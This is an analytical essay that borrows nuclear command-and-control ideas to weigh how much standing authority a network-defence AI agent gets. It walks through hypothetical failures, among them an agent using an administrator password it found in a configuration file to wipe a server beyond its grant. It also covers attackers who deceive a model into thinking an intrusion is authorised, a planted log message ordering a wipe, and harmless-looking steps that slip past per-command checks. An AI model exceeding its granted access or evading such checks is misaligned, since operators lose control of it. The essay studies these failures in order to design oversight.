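# Positive and negative control, delegative and assertive command: nuclear models for the authority of AI agents

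## The nuclear vocabulary, applied to an AI agent

Nuclear command and control consists of the arrangements by which a state manages its nuclear weapons, deploys them and releases them for use. It covers who may give an order, how the order travels, what the officers who receive it need before they can carry it out, and what happens if communication fails. Strategists developed a small vocabulary for comparing these arrangements during and just after the Cold War. Much of its current form comes from the American political scientist Peter Feaver, who in 1992 published *Guarding the Guardians*, a book on civilian control of the US arsenal, and the article *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*.

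AI agents raise a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI model with tools, memory and a goal, which chooses and carries out a series of actions. Somebody has to decide which actions it may take alone, which need a person's approval, and what it should do when nobody answers. The problem is sharpest in network defence and military use, where attacks move fast and an adversary may target the agent's link to its supervisor as well as what the agent protects. The nuclear terms apply wherever there is an order, a subordinate and an act that somebody wants to control. Whether an AI agent is enough like a nuclear commander for the lessons to carry over is a separate question.

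### Always and never

Every nuclear state wants its weapons to always launch when the proper authority orders it and never launch otherwise. Strategists call this the always/never problem. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, a comparison of launch procedures across the nuclear-armed countries, credit the phrase to Feaver and describe the two aims as in tension.

The tension comes from the practical steps a government takes to meet each goal. A government that fears a surprise attack can assemble its warheads in advance, spread them among more units, and give field officers the means to fire them. Each step makes a retaliatory launch more likely, but also removes a barrier to an officer launching without an order. A government that fears its own officers, or an accident, can store warheads apart from missiles, require a code from the capital, or require a second person's agreement.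 Those measures slow a launch and give an enemy more ways to prevent it. Feaver restated this trade-off thirty years later in a chapter with Giles David Arceneaux in Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022). They wrote that tight oversight leaves an arsenal more open to preemption (an attack on the weapons) and to decapitation (an attack on the leaders and command posts that would order their use).

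Positive control is the assurance that an authorized action will happen when ordered, even under attack. Negative control is the assurance that the action will not happen without valid authority. Both describe what a government can count on, but neither specifies who has the means to use the weapons.

Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* (nuclear command, control and communications), distinguishes negative from positive control by what happens when no word comes from the centre. A force that favours negative control fails safe, meaning that nothing launches, while a force that favours positive control fails deadly, meaning that the people holding the weapons can still use them. We can apply the same test to an AI agent by cutting its link to the supervisor and seeing what it can still do.

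The "never" requirement covers accidents as well as disobedience. Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, uses two of Feaver's categories. Accidental use comes from sloppy handling or faulty design. Unauthorized use means military personnel decide to fire without proper authorization, and Arceneaux describes two ways this can happen. An officer or group may subvert the chain of command for their own ends, or a field commander in a crisis may feel that only firing will prevent defeat. That commander shares his superiors' aim and exceeds his authority to serve it, which is also the most natural way to imagine an AI agent going wrong when its goal is to protect something.

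Arceneaux leaves aside another of Feaver's categories, use by third parties. The category should be kept for AI agents, because an intruder who takes over the machine an agent runs on may also gain the agent's powers.

The always/never phrase leaves out a third demand. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017), a chapter that compares nuclear with cyber operations, describes a trilemma because American political leaders also wanted nuclear weapons under far stricter civilian control than any other weapon. Some of the measures that secured this control made always and never harder to reconcile. For a military AI agent, the corresponding question is who directs it: the unit that uses it, the cyber command above that unit, or the elected government. An agent could act whenever ordered and never otherwise, and still take its orders from the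 wrong people.

### A phrase with conflicting senses

Writers on nuclear weapons use "positive control" in conflicting senses. Feaver and Geers write that civilian leaders in the United States demanded to "retain positive control" over nuclear weapons. They mean that the leaders kept hold of the weapons, which is closer to negative control in the terms above. Narang mostly uses the phrase for assured use, but he also writes of central authorities ceding positive control to the users once the restraints are removed. There it means roughly an officer's ability to fire. Arceneaux remarks in a footnote that the positive/negative pair "has been used with multiple meanings", calls it hardly intuitive, and cites a 2005 article on South Asia as a case of misuse.

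The confusion could do damage in practice. Suppose a defence ministry's contract requires operators to maintain positive control of a defensive AI agent. An engineer who takes this to mean keeping hold of the agent will route every act through an approval screen. An engineer who takes it to mean assured execution will make sure the agent can still act when the screen is down, perhaps by granting it some authority beforehand. The two systems would be nearly opposite, but both engineers could claim to have met the contract.

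From here on, positive control means only the assurance that an authorized action will happen when ordered, even under attack. This includes an order that the proper authority would have given but could not get through. Feaver and Geers explain predelegation, which grants authority in advance to act in described circumstances, in much the same way. The written instructions substitute for the order the leaders would presumably have sent.

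### Who holds the ability to act

Assertive and delegative control differ in who has the ability to act before it is needed. Under assertive control, the top authority keeps both the decision and the means of enabling action, so subordinates cannot act alone. Under delegative control, subordinates hold the ability to act, and some authority to do so, in advance. Feaver's book discusses this pair separately from positive and negative control, though neither pair began with him alone. In his notes, Narang credits the always/never problem to Feaver's article but refers to the 1987 volume *Managing Nuclear Operations* for both pairs of terms.

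Arceneaux places India and Pakistan near opposite ends of the range from assertive to delegative command. Indian civilians kept the warheads apart from the missiles and dispersed the components among civilian agencies, leaving the armed forces only the delivery vehicles. Arming a warhead required two codes from the civilian authority, entered at the same moment. In Pakistan, officers appeared to be physically able to assemble and release weapons even without authorization, and the state reportedly granted field commanders launch authority during crises.

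All of this rests on open sources about systems that governments keep secret, and writers disagree. Narang thinks Pakistan keeps very tight control of its weapons in peacetime and would loosen it sharply once a crisis began. Under this pattern, called conditional control, authority or ability passes to subordinates only when stated conditions arise, such as a crisis or lost communications. Narang argues that the two-way split between assertive and delegative command has hindered thinking about newer nuclear states, because every state hands over the ability to fire at some point.

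Feaver's terms are more worth borrowing than his predictions. He deduced the predictions because reliable data on new nuclear states were scarce, and he expected states with stable civil-military relations to delegate more. Arceneaux found the reverse in South Asia. India, where nobody has attempted a coup since independence, kept tighter control, while Pakistan, with its long history of military rule, delegated. Two countries are a small test, but it would still be rash to predict from the nuclear record which posture an organization will choose for its AI agents.

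Delegation also depends on how much the instructions leave open. Arceneaux counts detailed standard procedures as a sign of assertive control, since they bind the officer in a crisis, and their absence as a sign of delegation. He also quotes Jordan Seng, another student of small nuclear powers, on the drawback that crises are unpredictable and procedures fixed beforehand fit them badly. An AI agent can hold the same passwords under a runbook (a written list of which response goes with which alarm) or under a loose goal such as keeping the network available. Both arrangements give the agent the same ability to act, but the loose goal leaves it much more discretion.

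### Where the two distinctions come apart

The two pairs of terms are related, as Narang says. States that put negative control first tend to end up with assertive command, and states that put positive control first tend to delegate. Both pairs are still needed because the connection is imperfect. Two things can improve one kind of control without weakening the other.

Assertive command has weak positive control chiefly because the order to fire may never arrive. Survivable communications make the order more likely to arrive, which improves positive control without giving any officer a new ability to act alone. According to Arceneaux, India has taken some steps in this direction by preparing shelters for people with launch authority and trying to define in advance how command would pass from one person to another under any circumstances. Narang describes a class of "classic asserters", to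 which China seems to belong, that hand over the ability to fire only deep into a war, possibly after the enemy has already used nuclear weapons. Such a state needs a command system that can survive a nuclear strike and still send the order.

Feaver and Geers judge that hardening a communications system against every possible worst case would be prohibitively expensive, if it is possible at all, and that predelegation is "essentially free" by comparison. Narang adds that nobody can fully test such a system until it has to work.

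Delegative command has weak negative control because an officer could act without an order. Reliable subordinates are another safeguard against this. If a state picks, trains and checks its officers well enough, they are less likely to act without an order, and they still have everything they need to act if communications fail. Feaver and Geers call the risks of predelegation tolerable provided that commanders honour its terms with complete integrity, and they note that the nuclear establishment spends heavily to secure that integrity. Narang divides states that delegate in peacetime into two groups. Some, such as Cold War America and Britain with its missile submarines, are very confident in their procedures and people. Others would delegate because they doubt that their command system could survive an initial attack. He thinks even the confident states run a risk that grows over the years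 through complacency.

The table below is arranged by command posture and strength of control. The assertive row covers positive control and the delegative row covers negative control, because those are the kinds of control that each posture makes harder to maintain. The nuclear entries follow Narang, who offers several of them as hypotheses and one as rumour. The AI entries are invented examples.

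| | Strained control is strong | Strained control is weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Assertive command** (strain falls on positive control) | *Nuclear:* China, which seems to withhold the ability to launch until very late, confident that it could still release weapons after a nuclear hit. *AI agent:* it needs a human's approval for each consequential act; officers stand watch day and night, and a second link runs outside the network it defends. | *Nuclear:* North Korea in peacetime, if the rumour is true that its nuclear command once relied on the cell network, which an enemy would probably jam. *AI agent:* the same approval rule, with one approver, who answers through a chat service on the network under attack. |
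| **Delegative command** (strain falls on negative control) | *Nuclear:* British missile submarines, whose crews hold everything they need to launch, under procedures the state trusts. *AI agent:* its credentials work only for listed acts, and it has a long record in realistic tests of keeping to its instructions. | *Nuclear:* Pakistan's short-range Nasr missile batteries once they leave storage in a crisis, with few if any physical checks on firing. *AI agent:* it has a full administrator's password and a written instruction to use it only in an emergency. |

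The rows describe acts more than whole agents. If an agent can block traffic without a code but needs one from its supervisor for everything else, its command is delegative for blocking traffic and assertive for the rest.

### Authority, capability and custody

Much of the nuclear vocabulary depends on distinctions that everyday talk about "control" blurs. Lewis and Tertrais stress that "authority is not the same thing as ability". Authority is the legal or political right to order the act, while ability, or capability, is the physical means to carry it out. In most nuclear-armed countries, and possibly all of them, authority is held much higher in the chain of command than ability. Custody is a separate matter of who physically holds the weapon.

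In the nuclear cases, a person or unit can have some of custody, capability and authority without the others. A unit has custody without capability when it guards weapons fitted with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from arming until somebody enters the right code. A Pakistani officer of the kind Arceneaux describes has custody and capability without authority, because he could assemble and fire a weapon without permission. The American commanders whom President Eisenhower authorized in advance in the 1950s had to have all three. Feaver and Geers explain that predelegation was meant for the case in which every link to the political leadership had broken, so any lock that needed a code from above would have defeated its purpose. Each commander had to hold everything that goes into a legitimate launch order, so he could also make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone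 below him.

An AI agent's authority comes from its instructions, both the standing policy its operators wrote and whatever its supervisors tell it during the work. Its capability comes from the passwords and keys that other systems accept from it and the software functions it can call. Whoever controls the machine it runs on has custody of it, because they can switch it off, copy its keys or rewrite its instructions.

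Feaver and Geers's point about the predelegated commander applies almost unchanged to an AI agent. An agent with real advance authority to wipe a server must hold a credential that the server accepts without anyone else's approval. The server then cannot distinguish an authorized wipe from an unauthorized one. The only remaining safeguards are the agent's reliability and any records that let people discover an unauthorized wipe afterwards.

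The distinction between authority and capability also shows what a given safeguard can do. An instruction not to wipe servers limits only an agent's authority, while taking away the credential limits its capability regardless of its instructions. Lewis and Tertrais describe two kinds of code that fit this distinction quite well. An authentication code proves that the person giving the order is entitled to give it, and an enabling code unlocks the missile or the warhead. For an agent, a signed message from a supervisor is an authentication code, and a short-lived password that the supervisor issues for one task is an enabling code. If the agent misreads or ignores the message, it still cannot carry out the act without the password.

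The two-person rule also limits capability. Lewis and Tertrais describe versions in which two people must each enter part of a single code, so that neither can act alone. An operator could split a credential between an agent and its supervisor in the same way.

Network defenders already face situations where they are able to act but lack permission. Feaver and Geers mention Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers that the US government took down in 2011. Before the government could remove the malicious software from any infected machine, the Department of Justice had to notify the user and the FBI had to get the user's authorization.

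Custody gets less attention than the other two, and for software it depends on where the agent runs. If the agent runs on a machine inside the network it defends, an intruder who takes over that machine also gets the agent's keys. If it runs in a contractor's data centre, the contractor has custody, and the agent may lose its own access if it cuts the network off from the outside world.

### Four acts on a logistics network

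This section illustrates the terms with an AI agent that guards a military logistics network, the system an army uses to order fuel and spare parts and schedule convoys. A few officers supervise the agent from an operations centre. It watches network traffic and machines for signs of intrusion, and could respond in four ways.

(a) It could block traffic by dropping all messages from a suspicious address. Feaver and Geers regard silently discarding the traffic as the easiest and most passive defence against some attacks, such as a flood of bogus messages. The defender need not know who is attacking, and system administrators already have the authority to protect their networks this way. A mistaken block can be lifted quickly.

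(b) It could isolate one computer from the others. Somebody can reconnect it later, but its work stops in the meantime. If that computer prints loading lists at a fuel depot, the trucks have to wait for them.

(c) It could wipe a server and restore it from a backup. This would remove the intruder's software, but also every order entered since the backup and probably much of the evidence of how the intruder got in.

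(d) It could disable the server abroad that the attack comes from, by breaking in and stopping the hostile program or shutting the machine down. The server is somebody else's property, and its owner may be innocent. Feaver and Geers point out that it may have legitimate functions, even as part of another country's critical infrastructure, and they would require firm knowledge of who is responsible before any significant retaliation.

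*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to AI agents, offers two measures that help rank these acts. Criticality is how bad the consequences of failure would be, and reversibility is how far the effects can be undone. The paper argues that tasks with irreversible effects in the world, such as deleting a database, call for stricter limits on liability and a larger difference in authority between whoever delegates and whoever acts. Of the acts here, (a) is the easiest to undo, followed by (b). Wiping a server is partly irreversible. Disabling a foreign machine may be technically easy to undo, but nobody can take back having done it, so its criticality puts it at the top.

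Suppose that at three in the morning a hostile program starts encrypting files on the server that schedules fuel deliveries, and begins to spread. The same intrusion has knocked out the mail and chat services the agent uses to ask for approval, so its request gets no reply. What the agent can do next depends on the posture its operators chose beforehand.

| With supervisors unreachable | Assertive | Delegative | Conditional |
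| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Block traffic | No, in the strict form | Yes | Yes |
| (b) Isolate a machine | No | Yes | Yes, once supervisors have been out of reach for a set time |
| (c) Wipe and restore a server | No | Yes | Only if a further condition holds, such as a recent backup that passes a check |
| (d) Disable the attacker's server abroad | No | Yes, if the grant reaches beyond the agent's own network | No |

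The assertive column is probably stricter than anyone would want for (a), which ordinary security software does routinely without asking. An organization could exempt blocking and stay assertive about everything else. The delegative column shows the broadest delegation. Feaver and Geers expect that if cyber commanders receive predelegated authority at all, it will be for defensive operations, and such a grant would stop at (c). They leave open the possibility of predelegating (d) when there is no time to consult anyone and irreparable harm is imminent, and they suggest, as one limit, allowing a counterstrike only when nothing else can stop a grievous attack. The conditions in the last column are examples, and other designers would pick others.

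Under the delegative posture, the agent has standing authority for acts (a) to (c), meaning lasting permission to take certain kinds of action without approval of each one. Under the assertive posture, each act needs a release, which is a human's approval of that specific action before it happens. No human can give a release while the chat service is down.

### Paralysis, unauthorized action and mistaken action

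The logistics agent can fail in different ways that night, and the remedies differ so much that it pays to name the failures separately.

Paralysis is a failure of positive control in which a warranted action does not happen because authority does not arrive in time. Under the assertive posture, the agent detects the spreading program within seconds but cannot isolate the fuel server. By morning the encryption has reached the convoy schedules, and the supervisors, once back online, say they would have approved the isolation. A delay counts as paralysis only if the action was warranted. Had the alarm been false, the unanswered request would have done no harm, so a tally of unanswered requests overstates paralysis. A network under constant attack will also produce many small delays that hurt nobody.

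Unauthorized action is a failure of negative control in which the agent does something outside the authority it was granted. Suppose its instructions allow only (a) and (b). While inspecting the infected server, it finds an administrator's password in a configuration file, uses it to wipe the server, and rebuilds the server from backup. Even if this stops the spread and restores the fuel schedule by four o'clock, the act is unauthorized. An operator who excuses it because it turned out well still doesn't know what the agent will do with the next password it finds. The agent is like Arceneaux's field commander, who exceeds his authority to ward off defeat.

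Negative control also covers accidents. If a typing error in a script sends the wipe command to a healthy server, negative control has failed, because nobody authorized the wipe.

In a mistaken action, the agent stays within its authority but acts on false or misread evidence. Suppose the agent has standing authority for (b), and the burst of file changes on the fuel server is really a quarterly archive job compressing old records. Compression and encryption look much alike to the agent's detector, so it isolates the server as instructed, and the morning's convoys leave without fuel orders. Both negative and positive control held, since the agent promptly carried out an authorized action.

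This failure can happen under any posture. A supervisor who reads the same alert may approve the same isolation, and the mistake then occurs under assertive command with a valid release. Tuning the detector does not remove the failure either. Christopher Clary's chapter in Narang and Sagan describes the tradeoff in algorithms that search for mobile missile launchers. The more sensitive their designers make them, to avoid missing a real launcher, the more ordinary trucks they flag. Designers of intrusion detectors face the same choice, and a missed intrusion also does harm. A mistake does much more harm in act (d). Attackers can plant evidence that points to someone else, and an agent that disables the wrong foreign server does so on its operator's authority.

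Whether an agent's action is mistaken or unauthorized depends on how its grant of authority is worded. "Isolate any infected machine" seems to withhold authority over healthy machines, so every false alarm would be an unauthorized act. "Isolate any machine that shows these signs of infection" covers false alarms, and it is more workable because the agent can only act on signs. Under it, isolating a healthy machine is a mistake if the evidence met the stated standard, while isolating a machine on weaker evidence is unauthorized, even if the machine turns out to be infected.

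## The case for requiring a human release for each consequential act

An agent applies any grant of authority alone, however carefully the operator words it. The assertive position avoids that problem by giving the agent no standing authority over consequential acts. The agent may watch the network, work out what is happening and propose a response, but it needs a human's release before it isolates a machine or wipes a server, and the machine will not accept its command without one. The best argument for this arrangement comes from American nuclear history, because the United States tried looser controls and then spent decades tightening them.

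### From custody to locks

The first American atomic bombs had no locks. *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's 2025 history of presidential launch authority, explains that anybody who possessed a bomb in the 1940s could have detonated it. In July 1948 Defence Secretary James Forrestal, who wanted the military to hold the weapons, raised the matter with President Truman. Truman answered that he did not propose to have "some dashing lieutenant colonel" decide when to drop one. He left the bombs with the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose custody of them was his only physical control over their use.

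That control weakened once the United States began stationing nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe, including some on allied aircraft ready to take off at short notice. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, lists among the American fears an ally seizing a weapon and "a psychotic attempt to fire one". President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until there were plans to put locks on them. Some members of Congress also worried about loyal officers. The Archive's notes in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II* describe a congressional committee that wanted the weapons further from the front, so that a commander about to be overrun would not decide on his own to fire.

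In May 1962 Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, sent him a memorandum on what locks could do. Kennedy attached it to the order he signed on June 6, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Wiesner listed four possible aims, in rising order of difficulty:

- stopping a single deranged person;
- meeting the legal and political requirement that the United States control its own weapons;
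- preventing unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in battle;
- keeping a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it by force.

He expected the available hardware to give "probably decisive" protection against deranged individuals and to deter troops from unauthorized use. He did not think it could fully protect a seized weapon, which would take further work on mechanisms that made the weapon destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

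Kennedy chose the widest of the five programmes Wiesner offered. It put locks on the weapons assigned to allies and on those of American forces, including the ones on naval attack aircraft in European waters. The narrowest would have covered only the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the allied aircraft on alert. So the locks applied to the officers Washington trusted most as well as those it worried about. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work top priority. The Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon that infantry fired from a recoilless gun, turned out to be too light to carry a lock, although it was meant for the battlefield, where the committee had feared a hasty decision.

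### What the lock does

A permissive action link is a switch in the line that arms a nuclear weapon, and it closes only when someone enters a preset number. A higher headquarters keeps that number. If the president orders the weapon's use, headquarters sends the number down the chain of command with the order. The officer who has custody enters it, and the crew can arm the weapon in the usual way. Until then the crew can guard, move and load the weapon but cannot make it explode. As a stopgap for bombs that could not easily take the new switch, Wiesner proposed putting a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug and keeping the plugs in self-destructing safes.

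An order not to fire depends on the officer's obedience, while a lock holds even when he believes that his superiors would want him to fire. A skilled thief might get past some locks given enough time, and the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) accounted for this by defining use control as the measures that allow authorized use and "prevent or delay" unauthorized use.

A lock also works only if its code is secret. In a passage that appears in The Candler Blog's *The Truths Behind 'Dr. Strangelove'* (2014), the journalist Eric Schlosser reports, from more than one source, that the launch code was once the same at every site of the Minuteman, an American long-range missile. The Air Force denies this. If he is right, the crews could have launched despite the lock.

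The lock also no longer restrains anyone once the code has been released. According to an article in War on the Rocks on limited nuclear strikes, American safeguards concentrate on the period before the president authorizes use, but the danger of an unauthorized launch is greater after a first limited strike.

On the logistics network, the equivalent of the lock is the enabling code described earlier, a password that a separate approval service issues once a supervisor agrees. The fuel server accepts no wipe command without it. If the agent can also find a permanent administrator's password in a configuration file, as it did earlier, it can bypass the lock, and its operators have only forbidden the wipe, not prevented it. Wiesner wanted future weapons to have the lock built into their own electronics. The software equivalent is to build the check into the server, so that every wipe command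 has to pass through it. The enabling code should also expire after one use, or the first approval of the night would leave the agent able to wipe anything until morning.

### Why officers resisted

Schlosser writes in *Almost Everything Dr Strangelove Was True* (Common Dreams, 2014) that American officers feared a safety device would make weapons less reliable. According to a 1961 State Department memo, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, believed that "all is well" with the stockpile and that no changes were needed.

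The complaint about reliability combines two worries. The first is that the lock might break, but Wiesner thought the hardware was too simple for that to matter and believed most people by then agreed. The second is that the lock might work but the code might never arrive, which Wiesner called a problem of communication and management. He argued that, in the simplest arrangement, the code could go wherever an order to fire could go, and that controlling the weapons at all required some way to send that order.

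I think this is the strongest argument for the assertive position, and it carries over to AI agents with little change. A supervisor who can tell the agent to isolate a server can send the approval by the same route. The lock then delays her order by a few seconds and blocks only actions she did not order.

Wiesner's argument does not cover a commander who was supposed to fire if nobody was left to send an order. Eisenhower had given some senior commanders advance authority to fire in that situation, and Knight-Boyle notes that Kennedy left the instructions in place. The U.S. government was therefore locking weapons in Europe while allowing a few commanders to fire without hearing from the president.

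The locks did bring the officers one benefit. Kennedy had stopped the weapons shipments over the question of control, and the plan for locks let them resume. The army wanted its weapons near the front, so it had reason to accept the locks.

### The authority gap

Burak Oktenli, who studies how to govern the authority of autonomous systems, made a closely related argument about AI in a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. His main example is an intrusion that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. State-linked attackers convinced the developer's model that it was taking part in an authorized defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work of breaking into roughly thirty organizations, and people stepped in at only a handful of points.

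Oktenli infers that the time between a machine's reasoning and its action is shrinking, and that this opens a gap between the authority a commander holds and the authority the system exercises before anyone can intervene. American policy requires that commanders be able to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, but Oktenli objects that it supplies no mechanism for this. If a system acts by default while a person nominally watches, any action it completes before that person can stop it is, in practice, taken without authority.

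Taken literally, Oktenli's claim is too strong. A commander who has signed an instruction allowing the agent to isolate infected machines has authorized the isolation, whether or not she was awake when it happened. His point holds where the agent's authority was supposed to come from a human watching it, and the agent treated her silence as consent. Many systems that people call supervised work this way. Someone who favours granting authority in advance can accept his diagnosis and reply that the operator should have written a proper grant.

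He gives two more reasons to distrust an agent's own judgment. One is that a harmful operation can consist of steps that each look permissible. On the logistics network, the agent might block one suspicious address at a time until it had cut off a fuel depot, and a supervisor who required releases only for isolating machines would never receive a request. The other is that an adversary who controls what a model reads can often persuade it that a forbidden act is allowed, as happened in the 2025 intrusion.

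Oktenli would therefore take the decision about permission out of the model. A separate mechanism, at the point where the action would take effect, checks whether the action is authorized without relying on the agent's own claim. He would strengthen the check with a hardware component that the AI system does not control. The model's instructions and training remain useful as a first layer of restraint. The integrator can treat the model as a black box, which matters to a military unit that did not build the model and cannot inspect it.

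This is close to what Kennedy ordered for the warheads, but it is harder to defeat by seizing the equipment. Wiesner worried about people who seized a weapon along with its lock, whereas an intruder who takes over the agent's machine does not also get the approval service, provided that service runs somewhere else. The check does less to stop harmless-looking steps that add up to harm, because an outside mechanism that examines each command separately will pass all the small blocks that isolate the depot. Oktenli's remaining proposal is to require more authority for more important targets, which would help only if someone had marked the depot's connection as a target in its own right.

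He argues for a requirement but reports no trial of such a mechanism, so his article supports the logic of the design more than its performance.

### When nobody answers

Before a high-stakes action, Oktenli would have the system wait for a limited time and abort if it does not receive the authority it needs. Many supervised systems instead give a person a short time to object and go ahead if no one does, so the two designs differ only when the supervisor does not respond.

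| Supervisor's response within the time limit | Release required | Action proceeds unless vetoed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approves | Act | Act |
| Refuses | Abort | Abort |
| Does not answer | Abort | Act |

Requiring a release amounts to negative control by default. If the link to the centre is cut, as in Narang's test, the agent fails safe by not acting. It doesn't have to judge why the link is down, which is useful because an attacker may have cut it to change the agent's behaviour. Under the veto design, where the agent acts unless a supervisor stops it, an attacker who has already deceived the agent can jam the supervisor's link and have the action go through.

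If requests lapse after five minutes on the night of the attack on the fuel server, the agent's request to isolate the server goes out at three o'clock and lapses at five past, and the server stays connected. The abort ends only that request, so the agent can still copy the logs, warn whoever it can reach and ask again. But if the program really is encrypting the fuel orders, it keeps spreading until somebody wakes up.

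The rule that gives a bad result in the first case gives good results in two others. If the file changes come from the quarterly archive job, the lapsed request has saved the morning's convoys. If the intruder has planted a message in the server's logs telling the agent that headquarters has ordered a wipe, and the agent believes it, the server still refuses the command because the approval service has not issued a password. The agent may not be able to tell which of the three cases it is in.

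Oktenli's argument concerns irreversible actions against live targets, such as a strike by a loitering munition (a drone that circles before striking) near protected civilian infrastructure. Aborting the strike usually means missing the target but leaves everything else as it was. In network defence, damage continues while the agent waits, so inaction is a much less neutral default. The assertive position is therefore considerably stronger for disabling a foreign server, or wiping one's own, than for isolating a machine that is visibly being encrypted. Oktenli would let an agent act alone where the stakes are low and the effects reversible.

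### The understanding on nuclear use

Governments have come closest to agreeing on the assertive position in the case of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use them. Shanahan (2025) is a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, he welcomes the agreement but treats it as a first step.

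The understanding is not binding. Shanahan considers a formal treaty unlikely in the near term and is unsure how current or future administrations will follow up on the understanding. He also notes that a draft of the American political declaration on military AI called for human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States committed to the same human control in a 2022 UN working paper, which did not mention AI.

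Most of what troubles Shanahan falls under the word "informing." He thinks an automated launch is a well-understood danger and relatively easy to forbid. He worries more that AI in intelligence systems, sensors and conventional forces will shape what leaders believe, perhaps without their knowing that AI was involved. People under extreme time pressure tend to trust machines too much. A president could then make the decision personally, as the understanding requires, but rely on software's mistaken account of the situation. The understanding protects against unauthorized action but does little to prevent mistaken action. Whether a human approver catches an agent's errors is a separate question, with its own evidence.

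Shanahan also writes about agents directly, and expects that enforcing prohibitions on an advanced agent will be far harder than directing it towards particular tasks, which is a reason to prefer locks to prohibitions. The understanding shows that two rival governments accept the principle for nuclear use, but it covers nothing else, so it doesn't settle who may isolate a fuel server.

### The danger of decapitation

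A system that needs its leader's order to act fails if the enemy kills or cuts off the leader first. Feaver and Geers write that General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, argued in 1950 that senior officers must be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington. Better technology did not remove the problem. They write that declassified documents show American war planners still addressing the threat of decapitation into the 1980s, along with the difficulty of communicating with the national leadership during a nuclear war. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) still judged that American retaliation after a first strike "leans precariously on a vulnerable command system".

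Blair's analysis also suggests that central control can make a leader hurry. A president who doubts that the command system will survive has a reason to launch on warning, before the enemy's missiles land, or even to strike first. Blair considers launch on warning infeasible and unsafe because the warning and command systems are not reliable enough. Similarly, on a smaller scale, a supervisor who sees her connection to the logistics agent failing may approve the isolation, or something more drastic, on weak evidence because she doesn't expect another chance.

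An attacker may cut off contact between an AI agent and its supervisor without targeting the supervisor. In the example, the intrusion that made the isolation necessary also took down the chat service. An organization that relies on its supervisors' response times on ordinary days will overestimate how often they can answer during a serious attack, because the same attack can both create the need for approval and cut off contact.

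### Replies, and what they cost

One reply is to harden the link by giving the agent a telephone line or satellite connection that does not depend on the network it defends. Feaver and Geers's objection to the cost of hardened nuclear communications has less force here, because a second line to an operations centre costs much less. But someone has to staff the line around the clock, it gives an intruder another route to the agent, and it needs upkeep through years without an incident. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that the resilience of American nuclear communications may likewise depend as much on lasting political support and funding as on engineering.

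Another reply is to let more people approve, but the nuclear precedents are discouraging. Under American law the presidency passes to the vice president, then to the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the cabinet in order of their departments' founding. Feaver and Geers doubt that more than a handful of these officials would be ready to manage a nuclear war. The alternative, devolution, passes military command from the president to the secretary of defense and then down through the senior officers. Feaver and Geers consider it legally shaky and note that if communications return and fail again, several people may be acting as president at once.

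An operations centre can do better than that, since it can train its deputies and rehearse the handover, but the problem of several presidents remains. The duty officer might approve the isolation by telephone just as her superior, back online through another channel, orders the server kept running for the convoys. The approval service needs a rule for whose answer counts. Adding approvers reduces paralysis, but it also makes a forged release easier because each one is another account for an attacker to steal.

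A defender of the assertive position can accept that the agent will sometimes be paralysed and argue that the loss is bearable. Feaver and Geers gave this argument some support in 2017, when they wrote that the effects of cyber attacks are often transient and sometimes quickly reversed, and that attackers typically work at human speed, through many steps at which defenders can catch them. They argued that this should make advance authority harder to justify for cyber commanders than it was for nuclear commanders. The claim about human speed is now dated, because in the 2025 intrusion Oktenli describes, the model worked faster than any human team could. The claim about reversibility still seems right for many attacks, though not for an army whose fuel does not arrive during a battle.

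The American government ended up close to the assertive position. Knight-Boyle describes how presidents cut back advance authority as the Cold War went on. The last formal grant, for air defence of North America, appears to have ended in 1992, and in 1997 the Pentagon finished fitting coded control devices that removed submarine crews' technical ability to launch on their own. General Robert Kehler, who once led US Strategic Command, told her that officials had gradually recognized that "the risks outweighed the benefits." She adds that they could withdraw authority partly because readiness, early warning and communications had improved greatly since the 1950s. The logistics network does not yet have comparable improvements, because its agent can ask for approval only through services that the intruder has already knocked out.

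## The case for granting authority in advance

The logistics agent cannot get an approval at three in the morning, but its supervisors could have given it one the previous afternoon, while mail and chat still worked. Under the delegative approach, the operator decides beforehand what the agent may do if it cannot ask, writes the decision down, and gives the agent credentials that work without a further code. President Eisenhower did much the same for a handful of American commanders in the late 1950s, and enough of the paperwork is now public to trace how he did it.

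### Eisenhower's instructions

In 1956 Eisenhower allowed air defence forces to fire nuclear weapons at bombers attacking the United States. In May 1957 he approved a wider authorization that also covered attacks from the sea, attacks on American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. James Lay, executive secretary of the National Security Council, explained in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* (1958) that it could not take effect until the Defense Department had drafted detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and the president had approved them. Eisenhower approved the instructions in late 1959.

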